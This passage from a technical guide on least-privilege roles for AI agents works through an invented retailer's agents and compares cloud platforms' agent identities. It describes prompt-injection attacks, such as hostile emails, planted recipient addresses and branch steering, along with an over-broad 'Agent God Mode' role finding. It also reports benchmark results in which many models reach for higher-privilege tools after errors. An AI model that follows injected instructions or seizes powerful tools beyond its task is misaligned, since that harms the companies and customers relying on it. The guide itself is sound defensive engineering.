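AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Agents*, which covers an older product, uses a similar wildcard but recommends replacing it with specific agent IDs. Those IDs don't exist until someone has created the agents, so an administrator has to edit the policy afterwards. It would be sensible to include this edit in the deployment checklist.

### Keep agents out of human roles

An agent should never work under an employee's role, which is usually too broad for it. Reusing an employee's credentials also makes the agent and the employee indistinguishable in the logs. An agent can also gain an employee's permissions less obviously, through role chaining, in which a program uses one role to take on another. If Refund's own role is narrow but lets it take on a support manager's role, Refund effectively has the manager's permissions too.

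AWS recommends blocking this in two places. The trust policy on each human role should refuse agents, and an organisation-wide rule should stop any principal tagged as an agent from taking on a role tagged for human operators. The organisation-wide rule still blocks agents when someone writes a careless trust policy in one of the company's many accounts. It works only if both tags are present and correct, so agents must not be able to change tags. Employees should also be unable to take on Refund's role. If they used it to correct payments by hand, the retailer could no longer attribute every action under that role to Refund.

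Giving an agent an ordinary user account causes practical problems too. Microsoft points out that an agent can't satisfy checks designed for people, such as multifactor authentication or a requirement to use an approved device. The processes that remove access when an employee changes jobs might cut off an agent by mistake. The agent would also appear in the address book beside the staff.

Some systems, however, require a user account. An Exchange mailbox does, so Mail might need one at a company that uses Microsoft's email. Microsoft offers a special account for this purpose, which belongs to exactly one agent identity. It advises creating one only when necessary, because somebody then has to manage the account's licences, group memberships and user policies.

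### How the main platforms do it

AgentCore gives each agent two identities, a workload identity and an execution role. It creates the workload identity automatically when a developer deploys the agent, and the agent uses it to obtain credentials for outside services. The execution role is an ordinary IAM role that determines what the agent can do within AWS. Because the developer normally chooses this role, two agents with different workload identities can still share an execution role and therefore the same AWS permissions. In accounts that use AWS's role manager, AgentCore attaches a role automatically unless the developer picks another. In both cases, someone should check which role each agent has.

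Microsoft Entra Agent ID, now generally available, separates an agent's identity from its credentials. Each agent identity can have its own permissions but, according to Microsoft, has no credentials. A template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent identity created from it. Those agents also inherit any permissions granted to the blueprint. Disabling the blueprint blocks them all at once, which helps in an emergency, but an attacker who compromises it can also affect them all.

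Microsoft therefore recommends one blueprint per trust boundary, meaning a set of systems that the designer assumes will all be affected if one is compromised. In Microsoft's retail example, three agents handle store inventory, product comparison and supplier inventory. They share a blueprint because one team builds them and they run in the same environment, but each has its own identity.

The invented retailer should also run Mail and Refund in separate environments, with a blueprint for each, because Mail reads text from strangers and Refund pays out money. If they shared an environment and a blueprint, an attacker who took control of Mail's model and then reached its files might find the credential that Refund also uses. Separate identities would not help much then.

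Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes agent identities as a new type of principal, distinct from human identities. Agent identities use SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs identities that other systems can verify. According to Google Cloud, each agent on a supported service receives a SPIFFE ID, which looks like a web address and includes the path to the resource that hosts the agent. The agent also gets a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. Google ties access tokens to this certificate, so a stolen token won't work elsewhere. By default, programs can't share an agent identity, and other principals can't impersonate it.

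The SPIFFE ID depends on the hosting resource. If the retailer deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same name and code, the replacement gets a new ID and none of the old permissions. An administrator has to grant them again and remove the old grants, which stay in the policies but have no effect. This is extra work, but it stops a replacement from inheriting access that nobody has reviewed. On AWS, a replacement can inherit such access if the developer assigns it the old role.

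Many companies run their agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs in containers. Kubernetes assigns a service account to each pod, a group of containers that run together. A cloud provider can exchange the pod's short-lived token for credentials for a cloud role. Hirschberg recommends one service account and one role per agent type, with a trust policy that names the service account. If someone forgets to connect the service account to a role, the cloud software may fall back on the identity of the underlying machine, which gives the agent the same access as that machine.

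| Platform | Where the permissions sit | How agents can still pool them |
|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore | The execution role | Several agents run under one execution role |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The agent identity, plus anything inherited from the blueprint | An administrator puts a sensitive permission on the blueprint |
| Google Cloud Agent Identity | The agent's own principal | An administrator grants a sensitive role to every agent in a project |
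| Kubernetes | The cloud role connected to the service account | Several agents use one service account |

Google has the safest default of the four because sharing an identity takes deliberate effort. But none of the platforms can determine whether an agent's permissions suit its work, so an agent with a well-protected certificate can still have far too much access.

### Role sprawl and account limits

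Giving each agent its own role means that someone has to create, review and eventually delete more roles. Microsoft warns that inactive agents can keep their access long after their purpose has ended. Sharing a role makes the list shorter, but the reviewer then has to work out which agent needs each permission. A template can automate most of the work of creating roles, but it mustn't grant everything by default, which is what the toolkit that Unit 42 examined did.

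AWS's limit on roles per account is rarely a problem if each agent type has one role. The default limit is 1,000, and AWS automatically approves requests for up to 10,000. AWS (2026) doubled that maximum from 5,000 in May. A company with 200 agent types and separate roles for testing and production would need 400 roles, which leaves room under the default limit for its other software.

Creating a new role for every session would be unworkable. If Mail started a session every minute and nobody deleted the old roles, it would use up the default role quota in under 17 hours and the maximum quota in just under a week. Instead, every session can get temporary credentials from the same role. AWS allows each account 600 requests a second per region for such credentials and a few related operations, and a company can ask for more.

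Workload identities have a similar limit. AWS allows 11,000 per account and region by default and lets a company create 20 a second. Software that created one for every task at that rate would reach the limit in just over nine minutes. Microsoft advises against creating an identity for every meeting or document and suggests recording a session identifier in the application instead.

### Sub-agents that exist for minutes

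Some agents start other agents to handle part of a task. For example, Report might start a sub-agent that spends two minutes checking one sales table for errors. The easiest option is to let the sub-agent use Report's credentials, but then it can also post in the internal channel. Hirschberg adds that the log would attribute everything the sub-agent did to its parent.

Hirschberg prefers giving a sub-agent a narrower credential derived from its parent's. The software could request temporary credentials under Report's role with a session policy that allows only `sales:read`. This works because the sub-agent needs less access than Report. A session policy can't add permissions, so a sub-agent that needed `orders:read` would need its own role. The designer would then have to decide whether text that Report reads may start that sub-agent, just as the retailer had to decide what a ticket label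 may start.

If a parent agent takes on a sub-agent's role directly, AWS recommends including the parent's name in the session name so that investigators can follow the chain. When agents send each other messages through AgentCore, each runs in its own role session and no chain of roles links them, so AWS recommends passing an identifier with the messages to show which agent called which.

Microsoft supports temporary identities for sub-agents that need them. A coordinating agent creates the identity at runtime, the identity inherits its permissions from a blueprint, and the coordinator deletes it when the session ends. Microsoft warns that this adds an unpredictable delay. The coordinator also needs permission to create identities, which an attacker could abuse. The blueprint should grant very few permissions, since any identity the coordinator creates will start with them.

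### Should permissions belong to the task?

Like Christodorescu and colleagues in their GitLab example, Hirschberg is concerned that nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need. A role broad enough to cover every task gives the agent more access than any one task requires. On this view, permissions should be set for each task rather than for the agent as a whole.

The argument applies even to an agent with a narrow job. Refund's role lets it read and refund any order, although each case concerns only one. If the retailer has 100,000 orders on file, an attacker who controls Refund during one case could read and refund all of them. Credentials for that case alone would limit the attacker to one order.

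But something has to determine the task. This is easy for Refund, because the ticket system supplies an order number and ordinary software can request credentials for that order before the model reads anything. With a general assistant, the task may change after an outsider's text has entered the conversation, so the model can't safely choose its own permissions. The role still limits what the model can request.

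Task credentials also expire too quickly to serve as the agent's identity. The company needs a lasting identity that it can assign to an owner, review and disable. Hirschberg recommends one identity per agent by default. He would add credentials for each session only where the agent's access needs vary substantially between tasks and the company can check that the restrictions work. Otherwise, he thinks, the extra complexity may not reduce the risk much.

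The retailer can use each agent's role to set the most it can access, then add task limits where they make a difference. Refund should have task limits because it handles money. They would also help enforce the rule that Mail may label only the ticket belonging to the email it is handling, since its role covers every ticket. Report reads the same sales tables every week, so its role is already about as narrow as its task.

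### When agents may share a role

Five copies of Mail with two permissions each make ten agent-permission pairs, whether they share one role or have five identical ones, so sharing a role gives no copy extra permissions. Microsoft accepts a single identity when agents are interchangeable, the company manages them as a unit, and it doesn't need to know which one acted. If the retailer wants to know which copy of Mail applied a label, it can put the copy's number in the session name.

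Agents whose permissions have the same names may still need separate roles. Suppose the retailer opens a German shop with its own ticket queue and its own Mail agent. Both Mail agents need `tickets:read` and `tickets:label`, but a shared role would have to cover both queues. A hostile email to the German shop could then make its agent relabel tickets in the original shop's queue, so the German agent should have its own role. Two agents on the same queue should also have separate roles if one reads customer emails and the other reads only staff notes. The retailer is more likely to have to disable the agent that reads customer emails, and it should be able to do so without stopping the other.

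## Write the role's permissions

Each of the retailer's agents now has its own role, but the roles can't do anything until somebody attaches a policy. AWS recommends starting with no permissions and adding only those each task requires. It lists attaching a policy with a wildcard for convenience as a common mistake. A wildcard is a `*` that stands for every action or every resource. For example, a policy that allows `s3:*` permits everything that AWS's file storage service can do, including deletion.

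### From tools to permissions

A designer can work out the permissions from the agent's tools:

1. List every tool and the calls it makes to other systems. Refund has one tool that looks up an order and one that issues a refund.
2. Find the exact action behind each call. "Read" is rarely a single action. If the retailer keeps its orders in DynamoDB, an AWS database, `dynamodb:GetItem` returns one record to a caller that supplies its key, while `dynamodb:Scan` can return the whole table. Refund always has an order number, so it needs only `GetItem`.
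3. Name the resource, such as one table, instead of every table in the account.
4. Grant reading and writing separately, so that an agent that only reads never holds a permission to write.
5. Add the calls that the platform needs in order to run the agent, such as writing logs.

Some services make step 4 difficult because they grant permissions in bundles. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub's classic access tokens. A token with the `repo` scope lets an agent use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can write. An agent that summarises issues needs none of the write tools. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens let the user choose the repositories and permissions.

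A task sometimes has no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for the least-privilege grant for each task in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had more than one minimal grant, as did 3.2% of the Google tasks. The alternatives always authorised different operations. In a hypothetical case, one grant lets an agent read every mailbox in a company, and another lets it read and edit a single mailbox. Either is enough to read one email, but neither contains the other. The designer has to judge which excess would do less harm. Official risk ratings may not help much, because Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a program can request an operation) and another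 that reaches 11.

### A policy for Refund

In the invented example, Refund's two permissions are `orders:read` and `refunds:create`. If the retailer runs on AWS, the policy could look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ReadOneOrder",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "dynamodb:GetItem",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-central-1:123456789012:table/refund-orders",
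      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "CreateRefund",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:eu-central-1:123456789012:function:create-refund",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Each statement allows one action on one resource. The long strings are AWS's names for resources, which include the region and account number. The condition requires the request to come from the retailer's private network, so a thief who copies Refund's credentials can't use them from outside it.

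The `refund-orders` table contains the price, payment status and return status copied from the order records, but not the delivery notes. The retailer had already decided that the order tool should leave those notes out. Because the table is separate, Refund can't read the notes even if an attacker takes control of the software around the model and queries the database directly.

The second statement lets Refund call `create-refund`, a small program that runs on AWS's Lambda service under its own role. Only that program can reach the payment system. It also has to enforce the 200-euro ceiling. The policy can't, because AWS checks the function's name against it but ignores the amount Refund passes. The program should also check the order record and refuse a second refund for the same order.

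*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels where a designer needs to apply least privilege: which tools are visible to the model, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, the tool's arguments (such as a recipient or an amount), how much data the tool returns, and what authority a sub-agent receives. A cloud policy like this one covers only some of these levels, so the tools have to cover the rest.

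The role also needs a few policy statements for the platform. AWS publishes a sample policy for AgentCore that includes permissions to write logs and call models. The sample allows calls to every foundation model AWS offers. Refund uses one model, so its policy should name only that one.

### Limits above the policy

Somebody may later attach a broader policy to Refund's role, perhaps to clear an access error. AWS warns against adding permissions after such an error without first checking whether the agent should have made the call. Teams rarely remove permissions they grant this way.

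A permission boundary caps what the role can do, whatever policies somebody attaches later. AWS recommends one for every agent role. The retailer's boundary could allow agents to read single database records, call functions, write logs and call models. It should leave out every action that changes roles or policies, because an agent that could edit its own policy could give itself more access.

Companies with several AWS accounts can also set organisation-wide limits, which AWS calls service control policies. These suit rules without exceptions, such as that no agent may switch off logging. AWS does not apply them to the organisation's management account, so agents shouldn't run there.

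Conditions narrow the circumstances in which a permission works. AWS suggests four kinds for agents:

- Region (`aws:RequestedRegion`) keeps requests within approved parts of the world. Refund's policy doesn't need it, because both resource names already include a region.
- Network (`aws:SourceVpc`) is the condition in Refund's policy.
- Tag (`aws:ResourceTag`) limits an agent to resources with a certain label. This is convenient when resources come and go, but anyone who can change the labels can change the agent's access.
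- Time (`aws:CurrentTime`) compares the time of the request with a fixed date. It works well for a pilot project that should lose its access at the end of the year.

### How the layers combine

An action needs an allow that survives every cap, and no explicit deny. For a role whose permissions come only from its own policies, that gives

allowed = (role's policies ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation limits) − explicit denies

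where ∩ means that an action has to be in every set. A boundary or session policy that nobody has attached drops out of the formula.

Suppose an engineer attaches a policy to Refund's role that allows everything on AWS. The organisation's limits allow everything except changes to IAM policies, which they explicitly deny. Refund then makes four requests from inside the retailer's network:

| Request | Role's policies | Boundary | Organisation limits | Result |
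|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one order | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allowed |
| Delete the orders table | Allow | No allow | Allow | Refused |
| Edit its own policy | Allow | No allow | Explicit deny | Refused |
| Call the payroll function | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allowed |

The last request succeeds because the boundary lets agents call any function. A boundary written for all agents has to allow every call that any of them needs. For an agent that handles money, it would be worth writing a separate boundary that names the functions it may call.

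Resource-based policies are an exception to the formula. These policies are attached to AWS resources, such as DynamoDB tables and Lambda functions, and list who may use them. Within one account, a resource-based policy can usually grant access by itself, even if the role's own policies don't mention the resource. If it names the role, the boundary and session policy still apply. If it names a particular session of the role, that session can take the action even when the boundary or session policy doesn't allow it. Explicit denies and organisation limits still apply. When the role and the resource belong to different accounts, policies in both accounts must allow the request.

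A review of Refund's role alone could therefore miss access that somebody granted on a table or function. The retailer should also check the policies on its tables and functions, and write them for roles, not sessions. If an action must never happen, an explicit deny is safer than just leaving out an allow.

### Separate roles that reach the same resources

The AgentCore starter toolkit is the command-line program that created the broad roles Unit 42 found. It makes an execution role for an agent if the developer doesn't supply one. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the name of each automatic role ends in a code that the toolkit computes from the agent's name. Agents with different names therefore had different roles, as the advice on identities recommends. But the policy on these roles used wildcards for four kinds of resource:

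| Resource | What each agent could do | What this exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Read and alter any AgentCore agent's memory in the account | Other agents' conversations with users, and their later behaviour |
| Container images (packaged software) | Download any image in the account | Source code, internal files and configuration, including those of unrelated programs |
| Code interpreters (environments in which agents run code) | Run code in any of them | Whatever the interpreter's own role could reach |
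| Other agents | Start any of them | The work of agents with higher privileges |

Unit 42 named the result "Agent God Mode". Some of the grants made others more dangerous. An agent could read another agent's memory only if it knew that memory's identifier, but Unit 42 found the identifier inside a container image that the same role could download.

A code interpreter acts under its own role, so an agent that can use every interpreter can act with the permissions of the most powerful one. This grant is the easiest to overlook, because permission to run code sounds like a single permission. Refund's policy would have the same flaw if it allowed `lambda:InvokeFunction` on `*`.

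If the invented retailer had deployed its agents this way, each of its three roles could have opened all three memories. Mail could also have started Refund without going through the ticket system, which limits what a label can trigger. The separate roles would have done little to contain an attack in progress.

Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025 and received clarifications from AWS on 28 January 2026. AWS told Unit 42 that the automatic roles have "a flat permission structure" that doesn't follow least privilege, and that nobody should use them in production. AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 doesn't describe any changes to the roles themselves.

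Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells cloud security, but AWS's statement confirms the main finding. The demonstration took place in a test deployment. Unit 42 doesn't report an attack on a customer or estimate how many companies run production agents under these roles.

AWS now recommends a newer command-line program for new projects. AWS's current sample policy for an execution role grants no access to memory, code interpreters or other agents, but it still lets an agent download images from every repository in the account. AWS's own production example names a single repository, so anyone who copies the sample policy should limit it in the same way.

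### Policies from usage logs

Writing exact permissions takes time. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can speed this up by generating a policy that covers the past calls in an account's log. AWS recommends this policy as a baseline for agents that are already running, and it is better than leaving a wildcard in place.

However, a log contains only what happened while logging was on. Suppose Refund needs an action about once a year, at random. The chance that a 90-day log contains no example of it is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. The generated policy would then leave the action out, the agent would fail months later, and somebody would be tempted to restore the wildcard.

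The log may also omit some kinds of call. CloudTrail, the AWS service that keeps the log, doesn't by default record reads of individual DynamoDB records or calls to Lambda functions. Those are the only two actions in Refund's policy above, so a policy based on the default log would contain neither.

The opposite error, granting permissions the agent doesn't need, is harder to notice because a log doesn't show whether the agent needed the permissions it used. If a programmer wrote the order tool with `Scan` when `GetItem` would have worked, the log includes `Scan` and the generated policy allows it. The policy also allows calls that the agent made by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

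One way to find out whether a permission is needed is to remove it. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for the rules that software projects write for coding agents. It runs a coding task with all the permissions a rule requests, then runs it again with one removed. If the task still succeeds, Aletheia reports that permission as suspicious. The retailer could do the same in a test environment with a set of typical refund cases. A successful run covers only the cases in the set, so an engineer who knows the tools has to add rarely needed permissions by hand.

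Policies also change after the first version. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* describes the company's own design, in which the system uses recorded activity to propose wider or narrower permissions. Each proposal goes to review, and approved changes apply only to future tasks. An attacker who hijacks a task therefore can't get extra permissions during it by making the agent ask for them.

### Policies written by a model

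A language model can write a policy in seconds, so developers will ask it to. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests how well models do this. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. A model receives the task and a description of the environment, and decides which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs check whether the agent can do its work under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

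Models omitted permissions that the task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. A reviewer therefore has to check such a policy line by line, since making the whole policy stricter or looser won't correct both kinds of error. The tasks concern files on one machine, so the results may not carry over exactly to cloud policies. But cloud policies have many more actions to choose from, and there is no obvious reason to expect models to do better with them.

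A model's draft of the policy can still save typing. The designer can compare the draft with the list of tool calls and run the agent under it in a test environment. An engineer should review the policy before the agent reads any customer text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may lead to requests for broader permissions than the user intended.

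### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

Even a carefully written role may allow several ways to do the same task. It would help if agents chose the least powerful one without being forced to. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether eleven models do this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios.

In each scenario, the model gets a task and six tools, three ordinary and three with higher privileges. Any of the six can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the model has to change a setting for a test version of some software, and can either use a tool made for that version or override the setting as an administrator. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools always work. A model fails the scenario if it uses a higher-privilege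 tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, failed the most, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed less than 10%. Errors caused many of the failures. In 48 of the 53 scenarios that GPT-5.2 failed, it tried at least one ordinary tool first.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. One such method reduced a small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but only reduced its failure rate on ToolPrivBench from 68.8% to 62.5%. Another model's failure rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7% after the same training. This makes sense, because the tasks are legitimate and there is nothing to refuse. Training aimed at the problem itself worked better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's failure rate to 27.0%.

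Most companies can't retrain the models they use, but they can change the descriptions of their tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested such changes in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, with each tool labelled with its privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tested an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and to retry at the same privilege level after an error, both alone and with the labels. As a control, they used labels that gave each tool's typical response time.

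They also noticed that the original scoring passes a model that tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though a second attempt with any ordinary tool would have worked. The table shows how much this matters for the five larger models. The last three columns count any use of a powerful tool.

| Model | Fails by original scoring, no help | Any use, no help | Any use, labels | Any use, labels and instruction |
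|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 76.5% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

By the original scoring, privilege labels alone cut failures by up to 19.3 percentage points, while response-time labels didn't reduce them on any model. But in most cases the privilege labels only made the model try more ordinary tools before it used a powerful one. Adding the instruction had a larger effect. Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the scenarios without any powerful tool when it had both the privilege labels and the instruction, compared with 18.8% when it had neither.

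Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rates partly because, without help, it usually stopped after the errors and reported them. It completed only 19.9% of the scenarios that way. The benchmark counts stopping as an incomplete task, but a retailer might well prefer it to an agent that finds another way to pay out money.

These percentages depend a lot on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B failed 55.9% of the scenarios in the original study and 12.9% in the repeat. The tools were simulated, and Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition once. Their labels also separated the ordinary tools from the powerful ones perfectly, which a company's own labels might not. Newer models still seem to have the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that FORTIS, another benchmark, found substantial over-privilege in ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5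 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as an easy addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it. The more useful lesson for the designer may be to leave powerful alternatives out of a role if the agent is supposed to ignore them. Suppose `create-refund` stops working for a minute. If Refund's role also let it write directly to the payment records, the agent might do that and bypass the 200-euro check. The policy above doesn't allow this, so the customer waits for the refund.

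### Skills that do more than the task requires

The retailer chose the tools described so far. Agents can also install skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a certain kind of work. Anyone can publish one. A skill acts through the agent, so it can use the agent's permissions for things the user never asked for.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. One skill it describes records periods of concentrated work and charts them. The skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram and to collect details of the computer and the commands its user has typed, though the chart requires neither.

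The researchers collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and broken packages. Their system first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, and flags those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates requests that a user might make, and replays each one with the suspicious action removed. It counts an action as over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it, or if the task still succeeds without it. The first stage flagged 8,328 skills and the second confirmed 6,590, or 9.6% of the 68,312. The problem involved written instructions in 5,541 of the confirmed skills and code in 1,498, with some overlap, so scanning only the code would miss most of them.

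A language model makes the final judgement, so its accuracy needs checking. On 200 skills that people had labelled, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 good ones. At that 6% rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,700 of the roughly 62,000 good skills in the full set, which is more than half of the reported total. Wu and colleagues manually reviewed 300 of the flagged skills and, after weighting the sample to match the full set, estimated that 94.16% of the findings were correct. That leaves about 6,200 skills, so false alarms must be much rarer in the marketplaces than in the labelled set. Wu and colleagues did not do a similar review of the skills that SkillScope had cleared, so the number it missed is unknown.

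The count also depends on a strict definition. A skill is counted if one generated request contains one unnecessary action, even if the developer had no bad intentions, so the 6,590 skills are not necessarily malicious.

Deleting the offending actions from a skill can break legitimate tasks, because another request may need the same action. When Wu and colleagues tried it, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked. When they instead used skills rewritten to allow an action only if the user's request calls for it, all 249 tasks worked, and the number of over-privileged actions across the test requests fell from 472 to 54.

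Before installing a skill, the retailer should add the skill's calls to the list the designer uses to write the role, and reject the skill if it needs more access than the agent's job does. The role can't restrict everything a skill might do. If Report installed the charting skill, Report's AWS policy would stop the skill from reading the order records, but it wouldn't stop a script from reading local files and sending them to Telegram. The retailer would have to block the connection to Telegram in the network where Report runs.

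## Separate the agents that read untrusted content from the agents that act

An engineer writes an agent's role before the agent reads anything, and the role permits the same calls afterwards. If the Mail agent is allowed to label tickets, it is still allowed to after it reads a hostile email containing instructions on which labels to apply.

The remedy is to give the model that reads untrusted text no consequential permissions, and to keep that text away from the part of the system that has them. The model usually still has to pass something to that part for its reading to be useful. The main designs differ in what they let through, and an attacker can still influence whatever gets through.

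### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how ordinary software connects them. Suppose a user wants to send a file to a supplier whose address is somewhere in an email:

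1. The privileged model requests a search of the email for the address.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which the software stores under a name such as `$VAR`.
3. The privileged model sees only the name. It requests `send_email` with `$VAR` as the recipient.
4. The software replaces `$VAR` with the stored address and sends the file.

Whoever wrote the email can't make the privileged model call a different tool, because none of the email's text reaches that model. They can still choose what goes into `$VAR`. If the quarantined model follows an injected instruction and returns the attacker's address, the software will send the file there. Beurer-Kellner et al. similarly warn that a reply drafted by the quarantined model could contain private data in invisible characters, or a new injection aimed at the colleague who receives it.

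### Plan first, read later

In the plan-then-execute pattern, an agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text, but it still sees the results of those calls. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the assistant plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step, but it can change the body of the email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that finds a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can turn that email into a phishing message without changing the plan.

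The protection also depends on which tools are in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that has committed to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Even with only these commands, an injection could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the tool for the current step, so that an agent adding up costs has no access to email until the next step. This wouldn't protect the file assistant, which needs both commands.

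A fixed plan fails when a result changes what the agent needs to do. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest letting the agent plan again after an error. But if the planner reads the unexpected result before replanning, it has read untrusted text, and the new plan is no more trustworthy than that result.

Both designs belong to the catalogue of six patterns by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which all serve the principle that untrusted input must not trigger consequential actions. A further pattern, code-then-execute, is the basis of CaMeL, described later. The remaining three suit narrower jobs:

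| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action runs, if the attacker wrote the request |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a constrained value, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the values | The value for the attacker's own document |
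| Context minimisation | The model turns a request into a database query, and the software deletes the request before the model writes its answer | The query |

The last pattern helps against hostile users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. That instruction is no longer in the model's context by the time it writes the quote.

### Messages that can't hold a sentence

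The dual-model pattern keeps everything in the untrusted text from the privileged model, including facts that model needs. For example, an agent that fixes software bugs needs to know which bug somebody reported. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the reading agent pass on facts, but only as integers, decimal numbers, yes/no values or items from a list that the developer wrote in advance. The acting agent can use free text only as a stored value whose contents it never sees.

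They built three agents this way and compared each with an ordinary version:

| Task | What the reading agent passes on | Attack success, ordinary version | Attack success, restricted version | Task success, ordinary version | Task success, restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | Two integers for each customer review, rating its support for the product and its relevance | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
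| Arranging a meeting | Time slots from a fixed list | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing a bug | The number of a file and some line numbers | 94.3% | 0% | 49.7% | 14.6% |

The zeros are expected from this design, since the injected sentences could not reach the acting agent. The task results are more informative. A time slot contains nearly everything needed to book a meeting, so the restriction did not hurt the results there. But line numbers leave out a bug report's description of what the program should do.

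Attackers can still lie within the permitted types. The shopping agent uses the median rating, so a few false reviews won't change it much, but a seller who writes most of the reviews can set it. Jacob and colleagues describe a trading agent that follows social media, which anyone could mislead by posting many negative comments about a share. A false bug report could likewise send the repair agent to a security check that already works. Jacob and colleagues say that integers can't convey instructions. That seems right for a single rating, but a long list of integers could spell out a sentence in character codes, so it would be sensible to limit the list's length too.

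### CaMeL

CaMeL, published in 2025, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison, who says it fixes a flaw in his own pattern, explains it with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". CaMeL could handle that request as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the meeting notes, extracts the name of the document and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
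2. A special interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading the notes, the interpreter calls the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted uses. Any value computed from it inherits those labels. CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but they are attached to data, unlike Hardy's tickets for files.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policies.

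Suppose someone has planted a false address for Bob in the notes. The dual-model pattern would send the document to that address. In CaMeL, the interpreter can block the call by enforcing a policy against sending a private document to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. An IAM role can't distinguish between recipients in this way. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits outgoing email, an injected prompt can send data out in a plausible message.

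Somebody has to write those policies. Without them, CaMeL protects only the order and choice of tool calls, and an attacker can still set the contents of those calls. Even with good policies, an attacker can sometimes choose between steps that the program already contains. For example, if the program pays invoices marked urgent and files the rest, a sender can get an invoice paid by marking it urgent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. It also cites a finding that CaMeL's interpreter misses some influences of this kind, so a value can keep its trusted label even though an untrusted condition determined it.

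Christodorescu and colleagues note that the design assumes tools with clear meanings. An interpreter can judge a call to `send_email`, but it would have much more trouble judging a browser agent's mouse clicks and keystrokes.

### Protection and lost work on AgentDojo

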